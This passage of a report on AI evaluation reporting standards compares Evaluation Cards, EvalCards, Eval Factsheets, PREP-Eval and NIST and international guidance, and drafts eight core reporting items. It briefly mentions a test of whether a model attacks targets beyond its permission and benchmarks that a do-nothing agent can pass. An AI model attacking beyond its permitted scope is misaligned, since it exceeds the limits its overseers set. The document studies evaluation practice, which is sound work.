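The median completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, mostly reflects how many descriptions Auto-BenchmarkCards had generated rather than how thoroughly benchmark authors describe their work. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a generated description, so the median benchmark is one without, however well its own paper documents it.

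In the paper's profile of GPT-5, the 64 benchmarks with a generated description were 93% complete, and the rest were 11% complete. About 93% is currently the maximum, because two of the 28 fields, for a link to a preregistered plan and for whether the benchmark is still maintained, are empty for all 635 benchmarks. The completeness of the described benchmarks suggests that software can find most of the information in public documents. The median would rise to about 93% if the coalition generated descriptions for another few hundred benchmarks, even if benchmark authors published nothing more.

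Auto-BenchmarkCards checks whether its generated text is accurate, but not whether it includes the most important points. A description that listed a minor limitation but missed a serious one would still count as complete.

#### Results from a single party

Independent confirmation seems rare, but the 98.2% is an average over thousands of little-known models that few people would bother to test twice. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models (41.4%) had results from at least two organisations, and 19 organisations had reported scores for GPT-5. The program that matches benchmark names also affects the count. It was right 77.4% of the time in a sample of 200, and when it treats one benchmark as two, results from two organisations on the same test are counted as results on different tests. For matching models, it was right 98.3% of the time. Both samples came from the collection the team had used to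 develop the matching rules, so the program may well make more errors on new data.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agent results but only 0.8% of safety results. The safety figure may reassure readers too much, because the collection consists of benchmark scores and so omits uplift studies and red-team tests. It probably also includes few of developers' private safety tests, which outsiders cannot run.

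Reporting rules can do little about this finding because, although they can make a test easier to repeat, someone still has to pay to run it again.

#### Scores that disagree

Ghosh and colleagues report that 94 of 181 groups (52%) diverge. They also report that 7.2%, or about 65, of the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party had a divergent score. They present the two figures as equivalent, but a reader would draw quite different conclusions from them. The gap presumably arises because most of the 900 pairs have no metric in common, so their scores cannot be compared. If so, the 52% describes only the few cases where a comparison is possible, and nobody knows whether the others would look similar.

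The threshold also does not account for chance. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164 problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each one, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Real models solve some problems nearly always and others almost never, so their scores vary less than this, but the website could still flag some differences that are due to chance. On a test with 10,000 questions, even a 4-point gap would almost never be due to chance, but the website would not flag it. A fixed threshold is even less suitable for rare harmful behaviour. When OpenAI's page changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, the rate more than halved, but the website would not have flagged the 2.2-point difference.

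Some of the disagreements are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models that differ greatly in size, and if the two organisations tested different members of it, their results do not conflict. A flag is a good reason to compare two reports closely, but the flags can't be used to measure how often evaluators contradict each other without at least the number of questions, the number of runs and the exact model version.

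### EvalCards, Eval Factsheets and PREP-Eval

Dhar and colleagues propose the EvalCard, a short form for developers to publish with a model. It is much smaller than Evaluation Cards and lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. It also covers safety results and risk assessments by third parties. The researchers based the form on a review of 68 papers, which they sorted by whether the reporting problem made a result hard to reproduce, hard to find and understand, or hard to hold anyone responsible for.

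The third concern led to a proposal, absent from the medical checklists, that developers publish a way to challenge a reported result, name the team that must answer, and commit to a timetable for decisions and corrections. Such a rule would have helped when the Astra figure changed twice in a few hours, because readers would have known whom to ask and could have expected a record of the correction.

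The form itself is less convincing. It has one column for scores from "zero-shot" prompts, which contain no worked examples, and a single column for all other methods. When Dhar and colleagues could not find out how a developer had prompted its model, they put the score in the second column. A reader of the Gemini card therefore cannot tell whether a score in that column came from a known alternative or an unknown method. The form also has no column for the harness, so Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would look like the same kind of result unless the developer explained them in a footnote.

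The safety section has the same columns as the capability section. These suit a safety benchmark, but a report of a red-team test also needs to describe the attackers' effort and the safeguards in place, and the form has no fields for either. In the trial cards, OLMo 2 had a single safety score of 80.6, an average over six datasets, and the other two models had none. Dhar and colleagues found no third-party risk assessment for any of the three. Unlike most launch posts, the form makes these gaps easy to see.

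Bordes and colleagues at Meta designed the Eval Factsheet to document a test instead of a model. It has 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended. They cover who made the test and why, what it measures, where its data come from, how it works and scores answers, and what evidence there is that it is reliable. The questions about reliability would have exposed the problem with the twenty-question poison test, because its developer would have had to explain how anyone had checked that it measured refusal to help poisoners.

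Writing about the test separately also saves work, because the benchmark's creator fills in one factsheet that everyone who runs the benchmark can refer to. But the factsheet cannot describe a particular run. Both of Astra's scores would link to the same document, so evaluators would need a second form for the model version, harness and settings. Bordes and colleagues intend their questionnaire to work alongside other documents and to let specialists add questions for their own fields, an approach similar to a shared core with modules.

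The questionnaire gives safety little special treatment, listing it as one of 14 properties that a test might measure, alongside others such as efficiency and fairness. A separate proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, addresses safety much more fully, but only for chemical and biological dangers.

Bordes and colleagues filled in the three trial factsheets themselves, and in two of them they confused a benchmark with a related one. The factsheet for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, gives its size as 14 million images, but the subsets it lists add up to 1.35 million because they belong to a competition that used part of the collection. The factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, describes both a set of 80 questions and a continuously updated arena, which is a separate benchmark. If the questionnaire's designers can make these mistakes, other people will too, so a standard needs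 to include some form of review before publication.

| | Evaluation Cards | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the record | Benchmarks and individual scores | One model's results | One test, whoever runs it |
| Content | 28 fields, none compulsory | Inputs, languages, benchmarks, metrics, prompting, scores | 27 questions, some mandatory |
| Safety | Risk labels on benchmarks | Safety scores and third-party assessments | One of 14 properties |
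| Who does the work | Mostly software | The model's developer | The test's creator |
| Evidence of use | Public website covering 5,816 models | Three trial cards by its authors | Three trial factsheets by its authors |

Neither of the smaller projects reports use by outsiders, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their form to be useful. They propose to measure how long the form takes to complete and how well readers understand it, which would be sensible tests for any of these frameworks. Evaluation Cards has a working website, but most of the data in its database got there without evaluators' help, so the database's size is not evidence that evaluators have changed how they report.

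These frameworks mainly describe a test after it exists. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistration as well as reporting. To preregister a test, an evaluator deposits a dated copy of the plan before looking at results, so that readers can later compare the report with the plan. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

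If OpenAI had committed in advance to reporting Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at the "max" level of reasoning effort, it would have advertised 98.6% instead of 99.9%, a small difference. But with more settings and a noisier test, picking the best result afterwards could make an ordinary model look like a leader. In a safety evaluation, a developer might instead prefer to publish the setting with the least alarming result.

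Preregistration suits a benchmark with fixed questions better than a red-team test, in which attackers change their methods as they learn. A red team could still commit in advance to its budget, its definition of a successful attack and its rule for stopping, and record any later changes. Developers who want to keep a plan private could deposit a hash, which is a short code computed from the plan's file. The hash does not reveal the plan, but it will no longer match the file if anyone alters the contents.

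There is little sign so far that evaluators preregister their plans. Ghosh and colleagues plan to link their records to PREP-Eval once it is running, and their field for preregistered plans is empty for every benchmark. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for software that makes such plans checkable, cites that 0.0% completion rate as evidence that adoption is close to zero. The conclusion is plausible, but the field appears to depend on voluntary entries to a new website, so it would probably be empty even if some evaluators registered their plans elsewhere.

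### A permissive record or a binding checklist

Ghosh and colleagues call Evaluation Cards a "permissive reporting standard" because every field is optional. The website shows what is missing but gives no grades, pass marks or rankings. Their main reason for making fields optional is that people seldom complete documentation they have to type in by hand, especially when it repeats work they have done for a model report. They argue that a partial record is still useful because readers can compare it with others and see the gaps.

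They are clearly right about a collection of existing results. If the website accepted only scores reported with a temperature and an output limit, it would have to discard about 96% of its combinations, including many that readers want to look up. Errors are also easier to correct in an open record. The EvalEval Coalition lets anyone report a wrong or missing number with a source, and it keeps versions of the corrections.

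The case is much weaker for new evaluation reports. The website's fields cover only what evaluators already tend to publish, so they leave out information such as pilot runs, changes of plan and how long evaluators tried to elicit a dangerous ability. A standard built this way can make current reporting more consistent but is unlikely to improve it much. The radiology review suggests that firm expectations matter, since authors reported ethics approval far more often than model settings. Showing what is missing might shame some developers into reporting it, but Ghosh and colleagues have not yet tracked whether reporting improves.

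If a reporting format lets evaluators leave fields blank, readers have to guess what a blank means. The setting might be secret, unknown, irrelevant or missing from the file the software read. Requiring an answer, and allowing "withheld", "not known" and "does not apply", removes most of the guesswork and takes an honest evaluator a few seconds. It also makes a false answer a definite misstatement that others can challenge.

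People can still treat the completeness score as a grade, despite the absence of grades. Ghosh and colleagues worry that developers might present a high score as proof of a good evaluation, when it measures only documentation. Their own guidance could lead to a similar mistake. They suggest that a developer preparing a release use Evaluation Cards as "a direct checklist", in which a low completeness score means that the developer has left something out. But the score applies to the benchmark and is low mainly when no generated description exists, so a developer could report a run perfectly and still get 11%.

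Binding checklists have drawbacks too. A form with a compulsory answer for each of the 730 recommendations would be impractical, and even 28 fields per benchmark would burden an academic team that tests a dozen models on 30 benchmarks. Researchers can also comply in name only, as in the cancer chatbot study that cited TRIPOD-LLM but omitted the user prompts. These drawbacks are a good reason to keep the compulsory part short, but they don't justify making everything optional, particularly when a developer cites a safety result as a reason to release a model.

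Reporting standards should require a small set of answers about each new run and a link to a reusable description of the test, and leave the rest optional. Eval Factsheets already covers the description, Every Eval Ever provides a format that software can read, and EvalCards provides a procedure for challenging a result. None of the groups behind them has yet settled which answers should be compulsory for every run. Ghosh and colleagues are putting the recommendations from their review to experts in a Delphi exercise on consensus standards for evaluation, which could produce such a list.

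## Government guidance on running and reporting evaluations

Official guidance on reporting evaluations is recent. In April 2025, *Audit Cards*, a study of published evaluation reports, found that most regulations and governance frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. Since then, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international network of governments have both published advice for evaluators. The advice is voluntary, much of it is still in draft, and most of it concerns how to run a test rather than how to report the results.

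### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The draft divides an evaluation into three stages.

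| Stage | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | Define what the evaluation is for, then choose benchmarks that fit |
| Implementation | Design the test procedure, run it, track the results, find and fix errors |
| Analysis and reporting | Estimate the uncertainty, share details and data, limit the claims to what the test supports |

In the first stage, evaluators write down the construct, the intended use of the results, and whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or only something related to it. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI treats internet access as an especially consequential choice in the second stage, because a model that can search the web may find the answers.

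The third stage has three practices. Smith's summary and *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, together describe fairly clearly what evaluators should disclose.

The first practice is to publish confidence intervals or standard errors with scores. NIST has noted that some presentations of benchmark results omit them. The draft describes two sources of variation. A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and the questions are only a sample of those the evaluators could have asked. CAISI also warns that an analysis of this variation may leave out other influences on the score, such as prompt format or the conditions in which the model works. A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more depth.

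That warning applies to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. A confidence interval around the 62.7% score would have shown how much it might change with another run or other games. It would not have shown that Astra could score 99.9% under another harness, because the evaluators chose the harness rather than drawing it at random. Evaluators therefore need to report both the interval and the setup.

The second practice is to share details of the evaluation and its data. CAISI suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so that readers can see which questions a model got wrong as well as its average score. It also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. The third practice is to make qualified claims and not generalize a result beyond what the benchmark covers.

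This is sensible advice, but "consider reporting" is a weak instruction because an evaluator could follow the draft by considering whether to publish item-level results and deciding against it. A reporting standard would at least require evaluators to state that the results exist and explain why they are withholding them.

The draft covers only automated benchmarks, including tests of AI agents. According to Smith, CAISI considers such benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. The draft focuses on capabilities. Its introduction says that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness, but leaves evaluators to work out which practices do.

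CAISI took comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. *Best Practice*, a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited the initial draft in July.

### What commenters asked NIST to change

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so people outside NIST can read only those that the senders posted themselves and cannot tell how typical these are.

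The Princeton researchers want NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation alongside capability. They start from NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, which treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of every other quality of a trustworthy AI system. They argue that the usual benchmark measure, the share of tasks completed, cannot show whether a system is reliable.

Their example is an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. A steady agent might always complete the same 70 tasks out of 100 and fail the other 30, while an erratic agent might have a 70% chance of completing any task. Over five runs, both would average about 70%. But the steady agent would succeed in all five runs on 70 tasks, and the erratic agent on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17. A company could use the steady agent safely by giving people the 30 tasks it fails, but it would have to check all of the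 erratic agent's work.

The researchers divide reliability into four parts, each of which would add something to an evaluation report.

| Part of reliability | What evaluators measure | What the report would add |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome | Variation between runs on each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded requests, altered data and failed tools | The change in score under each variation |
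| Predictability | Whether the agent knows when it is likely to fail | How well its stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Safety | Whether it breaks set rules, and how badly | The worst outcomes and the range of severity |

Their evidence comes from 14 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 500 benchmark runs with five runs of each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call the findings preliminary and acknowledge using a limited set of benchmarks. The models are also at least a generation old, and the researchers are recommending their own metrics. Still, the argument about the two agents is sound however the newest models perform.

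On τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests, some of the answers in the marking scheme were wrong. An agent that confidently solved one of these tasks would be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, the predictability scores of nearly all the agents improved. Evaluators should therefore report which known errors they removed, since the same agent can look poorly or well calibrated depending on the version of the test.

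The researchers also had a language model check the τ-bench transcripts against rules such as charging the correct amount. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, but this could not be seen in the final accuracy scores. They conclude that releasing transcripts is necessary for evaluating the safety of agents, and that NIST should say so. They seem right that access to transcripts is needed, although transcripts of some dangerous tests would have to be restricted to a small group of readers.

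An agent that completes every task on every run must also be perfectly consistent, so the researchers go too far in claiming that reliability is independent of capability. The two can diverge widely only when an agent succeeds some of the time, as most agents do on hard tasks.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. At the price of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs under the Standard harness, five runs at a single level of reasoning effort would cost $130,000 to $250,000. Testing reworded tasks and failed tools would add to that. A reporting standard can avoid most of this dispute because it doesn't have to require anyone to measure reliability. It can require evaluators to state how many times they ran each task and, if more than once, how much the outcomes varied. Readers would then know when a score came from a single run, which provides no evidence of consistency.

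Other organisations wanted broader changes. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate field of evaluation and to address tests used for certification. It also asked NIST to consider readers without technical training, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on evaluation results. A reporting standard could easily meet this last request by requiring a paragraph in plain language on what a score does and doesn't support.

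### The International Network's advice to independent evaluators

The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union. It wrote *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. Much of the guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, but it covers elicitation in more detail.

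#### Objectives

Evaluators should first decide why they are running the test, then define the construct and check that the test measures it. They should check this by reading some of the questions themselves, comparing the benchmark with others meant to measure something similar, and asking whether models could have seen the answers in training. The Network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to choose constructs because software can score them easily. If they automate the scoring, they should compare it with human judgements on a representative sample.

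That last check would have exposed the faulty scoring in the twenty-question poison test.

#### Protocol

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including the choice of questions, prompts, settings and scoring. The Network advises evaluators to make results comparable, keep test conditions close to real use and control costs.

To make results comparable, the guidance recommends that evaluators always score every model's answers in the same way. How strictly they standardise the prompts and settings used to produce those answers depends on the evaluation's purpose, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. ARC Prize's two harnesses reflect the same choice about how strictly to standardise.

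#### Elicitation

The Network treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which evaluators change the prompt or settings, see what happens and try again. The danger is that they end up with a setup that suits the particular questions they practised on. To avoid this, they should divide the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
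- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the setup is final and which alone produces the reported score

The Network says that failing to keep tuning questions separate from the final ones is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to reserve 20–30% of the questions for the final score, which makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. On HumanEval, that would leave about 33 to 49 of the 164 problems. Using a quarter of the questions instead of all of them roughly doubles the margin of error. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

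A score on a quarter of HumanEval is not directly comparable with another evaluator's score on all of it, because the quarter might be easier or harder than the rest. The Network advises evaluators to document how they split the benchmark. A report needs to include that information, preferably with the list of questions.

Evaluators should keep a record of every configuration they tried, the reason for each change and its effect on the results. A reader could use this record to judge whether a model scored low on a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the evaluator gave up early.

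When evaluators run each question several times, the score also depends on how they combine the attempts. Under a rule called pass@k, a model passes a question if any of its k attempts succeeds. With five attempts per task, the erratic agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score 70% if evaluators averaged the attempts, about 84% if they counted tasks on which most attempts succeeded, and 99.8% under pass@5. The Network therefore wants evaluators to document both the metric and how they combined the attempts.

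#### Advice on reporting

The guide has no section on reporting, and the Network places the interpretation of results outside the guide's scope. But advice relevant to reports is scattered through the text, and the differences in its wording matter.

| The Network tells evaluators to report | The Network tells evaluators to document or record |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the evaluation | Each change to the prompts or settings, and its effect |
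| The level of reasoning effort | Temperature and similar settings |
| The uncertainty of the results | The company serving the model and any known details of how it does so |
| Signs in the model's output that it recognised the test | Whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them |
| | The division of the questions into sets |
| | The number of attempts, the metric and the method of combining scores |
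| | The model version, the version of the code, and full logs |

Evaluators could keep everything in the right-hand column in their own files. The Network says that documenting changes to the setup lets others judge whether a test was fair, so it presumably expects evaluators to share at least some of these records, but it doesn't say which ones or with whom. Anyone drafting a reporting standard could use the right-hand column as a list of candidate items. Evaluators who follow the guide will already have the information, so the standard would only have to tell them to publish it or explain why they cannot.

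The glossary calls preregistration best practice and extends it to a draft of the report, but the sections on running an evaluation give no instructions for it.

#### Exclusions

The Network leaves out six kinds of evaluation: agent tasks, red-team and other safeguard tests, assessments that depend on specialist judgement, propensity tests, uplift studies, and open-world evaluations, a new approach still being developed. It refers readers to other sources for some of these. For agent tasks, for example, it cites the draft NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

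The Network excludes refusal tests even when software runs and scores them, so the guide would not cover the poison test, although it includes advice on checking automated scores. The Network also says that many of the guide's practices apply to agents. The guide was not written for refusal tests or agent tests, but evaluators working on either would still benefit from reading it.

### A short official list for any evaluation

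The Network's members have also written a series of blog posts, and Canada's contribution deals directly with reporting. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (AAIMES is an abbreviation of the Network's name) sets out principles for developers, independent testers, government agencies and academics, and says that they apply beyond automated tests. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

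- the purpose of the measurement and the situations it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model or system they tested, with its settings
- the limits on interpreting the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

The explanations add requirements to some of these items. Evaluators should report the version and prompt of any language model that scored answers, the instructions given to any human scorers, and how far humans checked automated scores. When discussing an evaluation's purpose, the post distinguishes a typical user, who asks a question once, from an attacker, who may rephrase it hundreds of times. A refusal rate measured with single questions could reassure a company about the typical user but provide little evidence about the attacker.

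The item on conflicts of interest fills a gap in the Network's guide. *Audit Cards* found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' conflicts of interest, backgrounds, and level of access to the model.

The post also allows evaluators to withhold dangerous material, methods for getting past safeguards, and test questions that developers might use in training. Evaluators may give trusted bodies and the model's developer details that they withhold from the public. The public report should still describe how the evaluators made and checked their data.

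Of all the official texts from NIST and the Network, this blog post comes closest to a cross-domain reporting standard, but it contains only proposals. It has no numbered items to complete and no test of whether a report complies, so two evaluators could both claim to follow it while disclosing very different amounts. Its proposed disclosures include, for instance, any settings "that could modulate evaluation results", such as temperature and prompts. The harness fits that description, but a careless evaluator could easily leave it out.

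The post's general list also omits details that particular types of test need. For example, a red team could describe its purpose, method and model without saying how many hours it spent attacking the safeguards. The post says evaluators are likely to make more use of report templates and links to one from CAISI, but it cautions that templates must be flexible enough to cover different kinds of evaluation. A template could do this with a common core and extra modules for particular types of evaluation.

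### The draft on uplift studies

In its January notice, CAISI said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. CAISI has accordingly changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

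Benchmark guidance is a poor fit for uplift studies because their results depend on people. Readers need to know, for example, who took part and whether the group without the model could search the internet. If that group could not, the measured uplift might include help that a search engine would have given.

People also use the word "uplift" loosely, which could lead evaluators to follow the wrong guidance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which Scale AI tested about 30 models. A researcher at Scale said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The questions test whether a model answers risky requests accurately, and the best models were right about 67% of the time. But testing a model without human users cannot measure uplift, so a report on DualChem should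 follow guidance for benchmarks and not present its scores as uplift.

During the comment period, anyone working on a cross-domain standard can ask NIST to use shared terms and items across its two drafts. They should not treat the uplift draft as settled, because NIST may still change it considerably.

### Formal standards and other NIST projects

A NIST guideline is advice from one government agency, while formal standards come from recognised standards organisations such as ISO and IEC, which jointly develop international standards for information technology. Buyers and regulators can refer to these standards in contracts and rules.

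NIST is preparing "zero drafts", texts that could become standards of this kind. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) concerns a standard for documenting datasets and models. It leaves open which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or merely suggested, and how to include descriptions of testing. If NIST and its partners settle those questions, a model report that followed the standard would have to include at least some information about evaluations. A separate zero draft deals with testing itself and is the subject of a blog post by rafalfryc, *Comments for NIST’s “Zero Draft” on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*.

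Another NIST project, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader but has less to do with reports. It introduces a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of any AI system, from simple statistical models to agents. Comments closed on 6 October 2026. Because each organisation designs its own assessment, the tests are likely to vary, and readers will need good reports to compare them. NIST is also working with the US government's purchasing agency on "guidelines and checklists" for federal bodies that want to evaluate AI before using it, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

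Some of the vocabulary in this field already comes from ISO/IEC. For example, the NIST benchmark draft adapts its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a document on trustworthiness. Shared definitions help readers compare reports but do not specify what evaluators should disclose.

Formal testing standards may not have the same gaps as the guidance from NIST and the Network. Anyone drafting a cross-domain standard should therefore search the catalogues of ISO/IEC and China's national standards bodies before writing a new rule.

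### Which types of evaluation have official guidance

The available guidance from NIST and the Network covers the main types of evaluation very unevenly.

| Type of evaluation | Guidance specific to this type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability benchmark | The Network's *Best Practice*, with scattered advice on reporting; NIST AI 800-2, with a stage on reporting | Network guide published; NIST text in draft |
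| Agent task scored by software | NIST AI 800-2 | Draft |
| Uplift study | NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft |
| Propensity test | NIST AI 800-2 in part, if software scores the test | Draft |
| Red-team or other safeguard test | None, apart from the Canadian post's advice on what to withhold | No draft |
| Assessment by specialists | None | No draft |

The Canadian post's five general items apply to every type of evaluation in the table. For automated capability benchmarks, evaluators can also use the Network's published advice. For the other types, they have only the five items and, in some cases, a draft.

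To follow the Canadian post, OpenAI would have to explain the purpose, method, settings and uncertainty of its test of whether a model attacks targets beyond its permission. But neither the post nor the Network's guide would specifically require OpenAI to report how clearly the instructions marked the permitted target, or how it decided that a model had gone too far. Changing either could greatly change the measured rate of such attacks, even if the model stayed the same.

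## Items common to all evaluations: the claim, the system tested and the test conditions

Canada's five items are worded too loosely to check a report against. Anyone drafting a cross-domain standard has to decide what a mathematics benchmark and a test of hacking skill have in common, then write items precise enough that a reader can tell when a report omits something.

### One standard or many

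The best argument for a single standard is that people already compare results across fields. An official assessing a new model may read its results on mathematics, hacking and biology tests in the same week. If the three reports describe the model, its settings and its budget differently, the official can't tell whether the evaluators tested the same system.

Separate standards also duplicate work and produce different vocabularies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses "task" for the questions a model answers and "phenomenon" for the ability behind them. Other researchers call the questions the "dataset" and the ability the "task", so the meaning of "task" depends on the paper.

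An item that fits every evaluation may be too general to be useful, like Canada's request for settings that affect the result. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) map the elements of an evaluation without imposing a rigid format, and note that not every evaluation has every element. Even this broad framework leaves out studies of a system's effects on people in real settings.

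Long forms are also a burden, and methods change quickly. The TRIPOD-LLM checklist, drafted in 2024, had no row for the harness or reasoning effort. Two years later, changing either one changed Astra's score by tens of points.

Dividing a standard into a core and modules answers part of this objection. An item belongs in the core if leaving it out could mislead readers of any evaluation, as leaving out the model's version could. The instructions given to human participants don't meet that test, so they belong in a module for uplift studies. Evaluators can report the limits on a run under the core, and whether they reset the computer between tasks under a module for agent tasks. The drafters can then revise the agent module every few months without changing the core.

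Reporting would still be burdensome for complicated tests. An evaluator who checks whether an agent attacks forbidden targets would have to complete the core items, the agent module and a safety module. Someone also has to check the combinations of modules for gaps like those in TRIPOD-LLM. This extra work seems acceptable, because most core items cover facts that evaluators need anyway to run the test.

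Fields that already have a checklist don't need a separate one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) suggests that existing guidelines absorb VERSIO-AI, a checklist for capability claims in any discipline, and that evaluators use it alone only where no guideline covers their type of test. A shared core could work the same way, with its items included in the next version of TRIPOD-LLM for medical researchers.

Evaluators should answer every core item or explain why they can't. Bean and colleagues recommend the same for their own checklist, and the long list in Evaluation Cards includes a similar question. Some researchers already do this unprompted. The appendix to *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through a checklist for agent benchmarks and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

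### Eight core items

The draft below lists the items in the order an evaluator meets them. The entries are invented for a fictional company that is testing a coding model, Model X, to decide whether it may propose changes to the company's own programs. The test uses SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software.

| Item | Inadequate entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and decision | "Model X is an excellent engineer." | "Model X writes a change that passes a project's tests in about 60% of cases. We will use this to decide whether it may propose changes for our engineers to review. The result does not support letting it work without review." |
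| 2. Construct and argument | "The benchmark measures coding ability." | "We want to measure skill at changing an existing program from a written request. The tasks come from real projects, but a change can pass the tests and still be incomplete. We read 30 passing changes, and four were incomplete." |
| 3. Model, access and reasoning | "Model X, latest version." | "Model X, snapshot of 3 August 2026, through the developer's public API on 20–22 August, with reasoning effort at 'high'." |
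| 4. Harness, tools, prompts and budgets | "Standard agent setup." | "Harness Y, version 2.1, with code and prompts at this link. Command line, no internet. At most 250 turns, 16 million tokens and three hours per task." |
| 5. Elicitation and attempts | "We optimised the prompt." | "Two engineers spent three days comparing six prompts on 40 tasks that we left out of the score. One attempt per task, without feedback. The score was 57% at half the token budget and 60% at the full budget." |
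| 6. Benchmark version, contamination and defects | "SWE-bench Pro." | "The other 691 of the 731 public tasks, downloaded on 1 August 2026. We deleted later changes from each project's history but did not test for memorised answers. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. We removed none." |
| 7. Evaluator, funding and conflicts | "An independent evaluation." | "Our own staff ran the test and we paid for it. The developer did not see the report in advance. We hold no shares in it." |
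| 8. Departures and unreported runs | Blank | "We registered no plan. We also ran the model at 'medium' effort, where it scored 55%. One run at 'high' crashed after 212 tasks, and we repeated it in full." |

### The claim and the construct

For the first item, the claim, the evaluator states what the result supports, which decision it informs, and what similar conclusion readers might be tempted to draw that it does not support. This makes it easier to spot claims that go beyond the test. GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, is a mild example. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of such problems, but they want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

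For the second item, a report must define the construct, state what the definition leaves out, and argue that the tasks measure the construct. Researchers call the strength of that argument construct validity. Bean's team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences. They found that 78.2% defined the construct, although nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity. These figures are approximate, because one reviewer coded most of the papers and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people coded.

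The questions can fail to represent the construct even when each one is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

For agents, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The twenty-question poison test lacks outcome validity because its scoring could count a harmful reply as a refusal.

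Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline section of τ-bench, the customer service test, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In 38% of the tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a ticket change that the rules do not allow, and the agent passes if it leaves the bookings unchanged. A do-nothing agent takes little effort to run, and a report can give its score in one line. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

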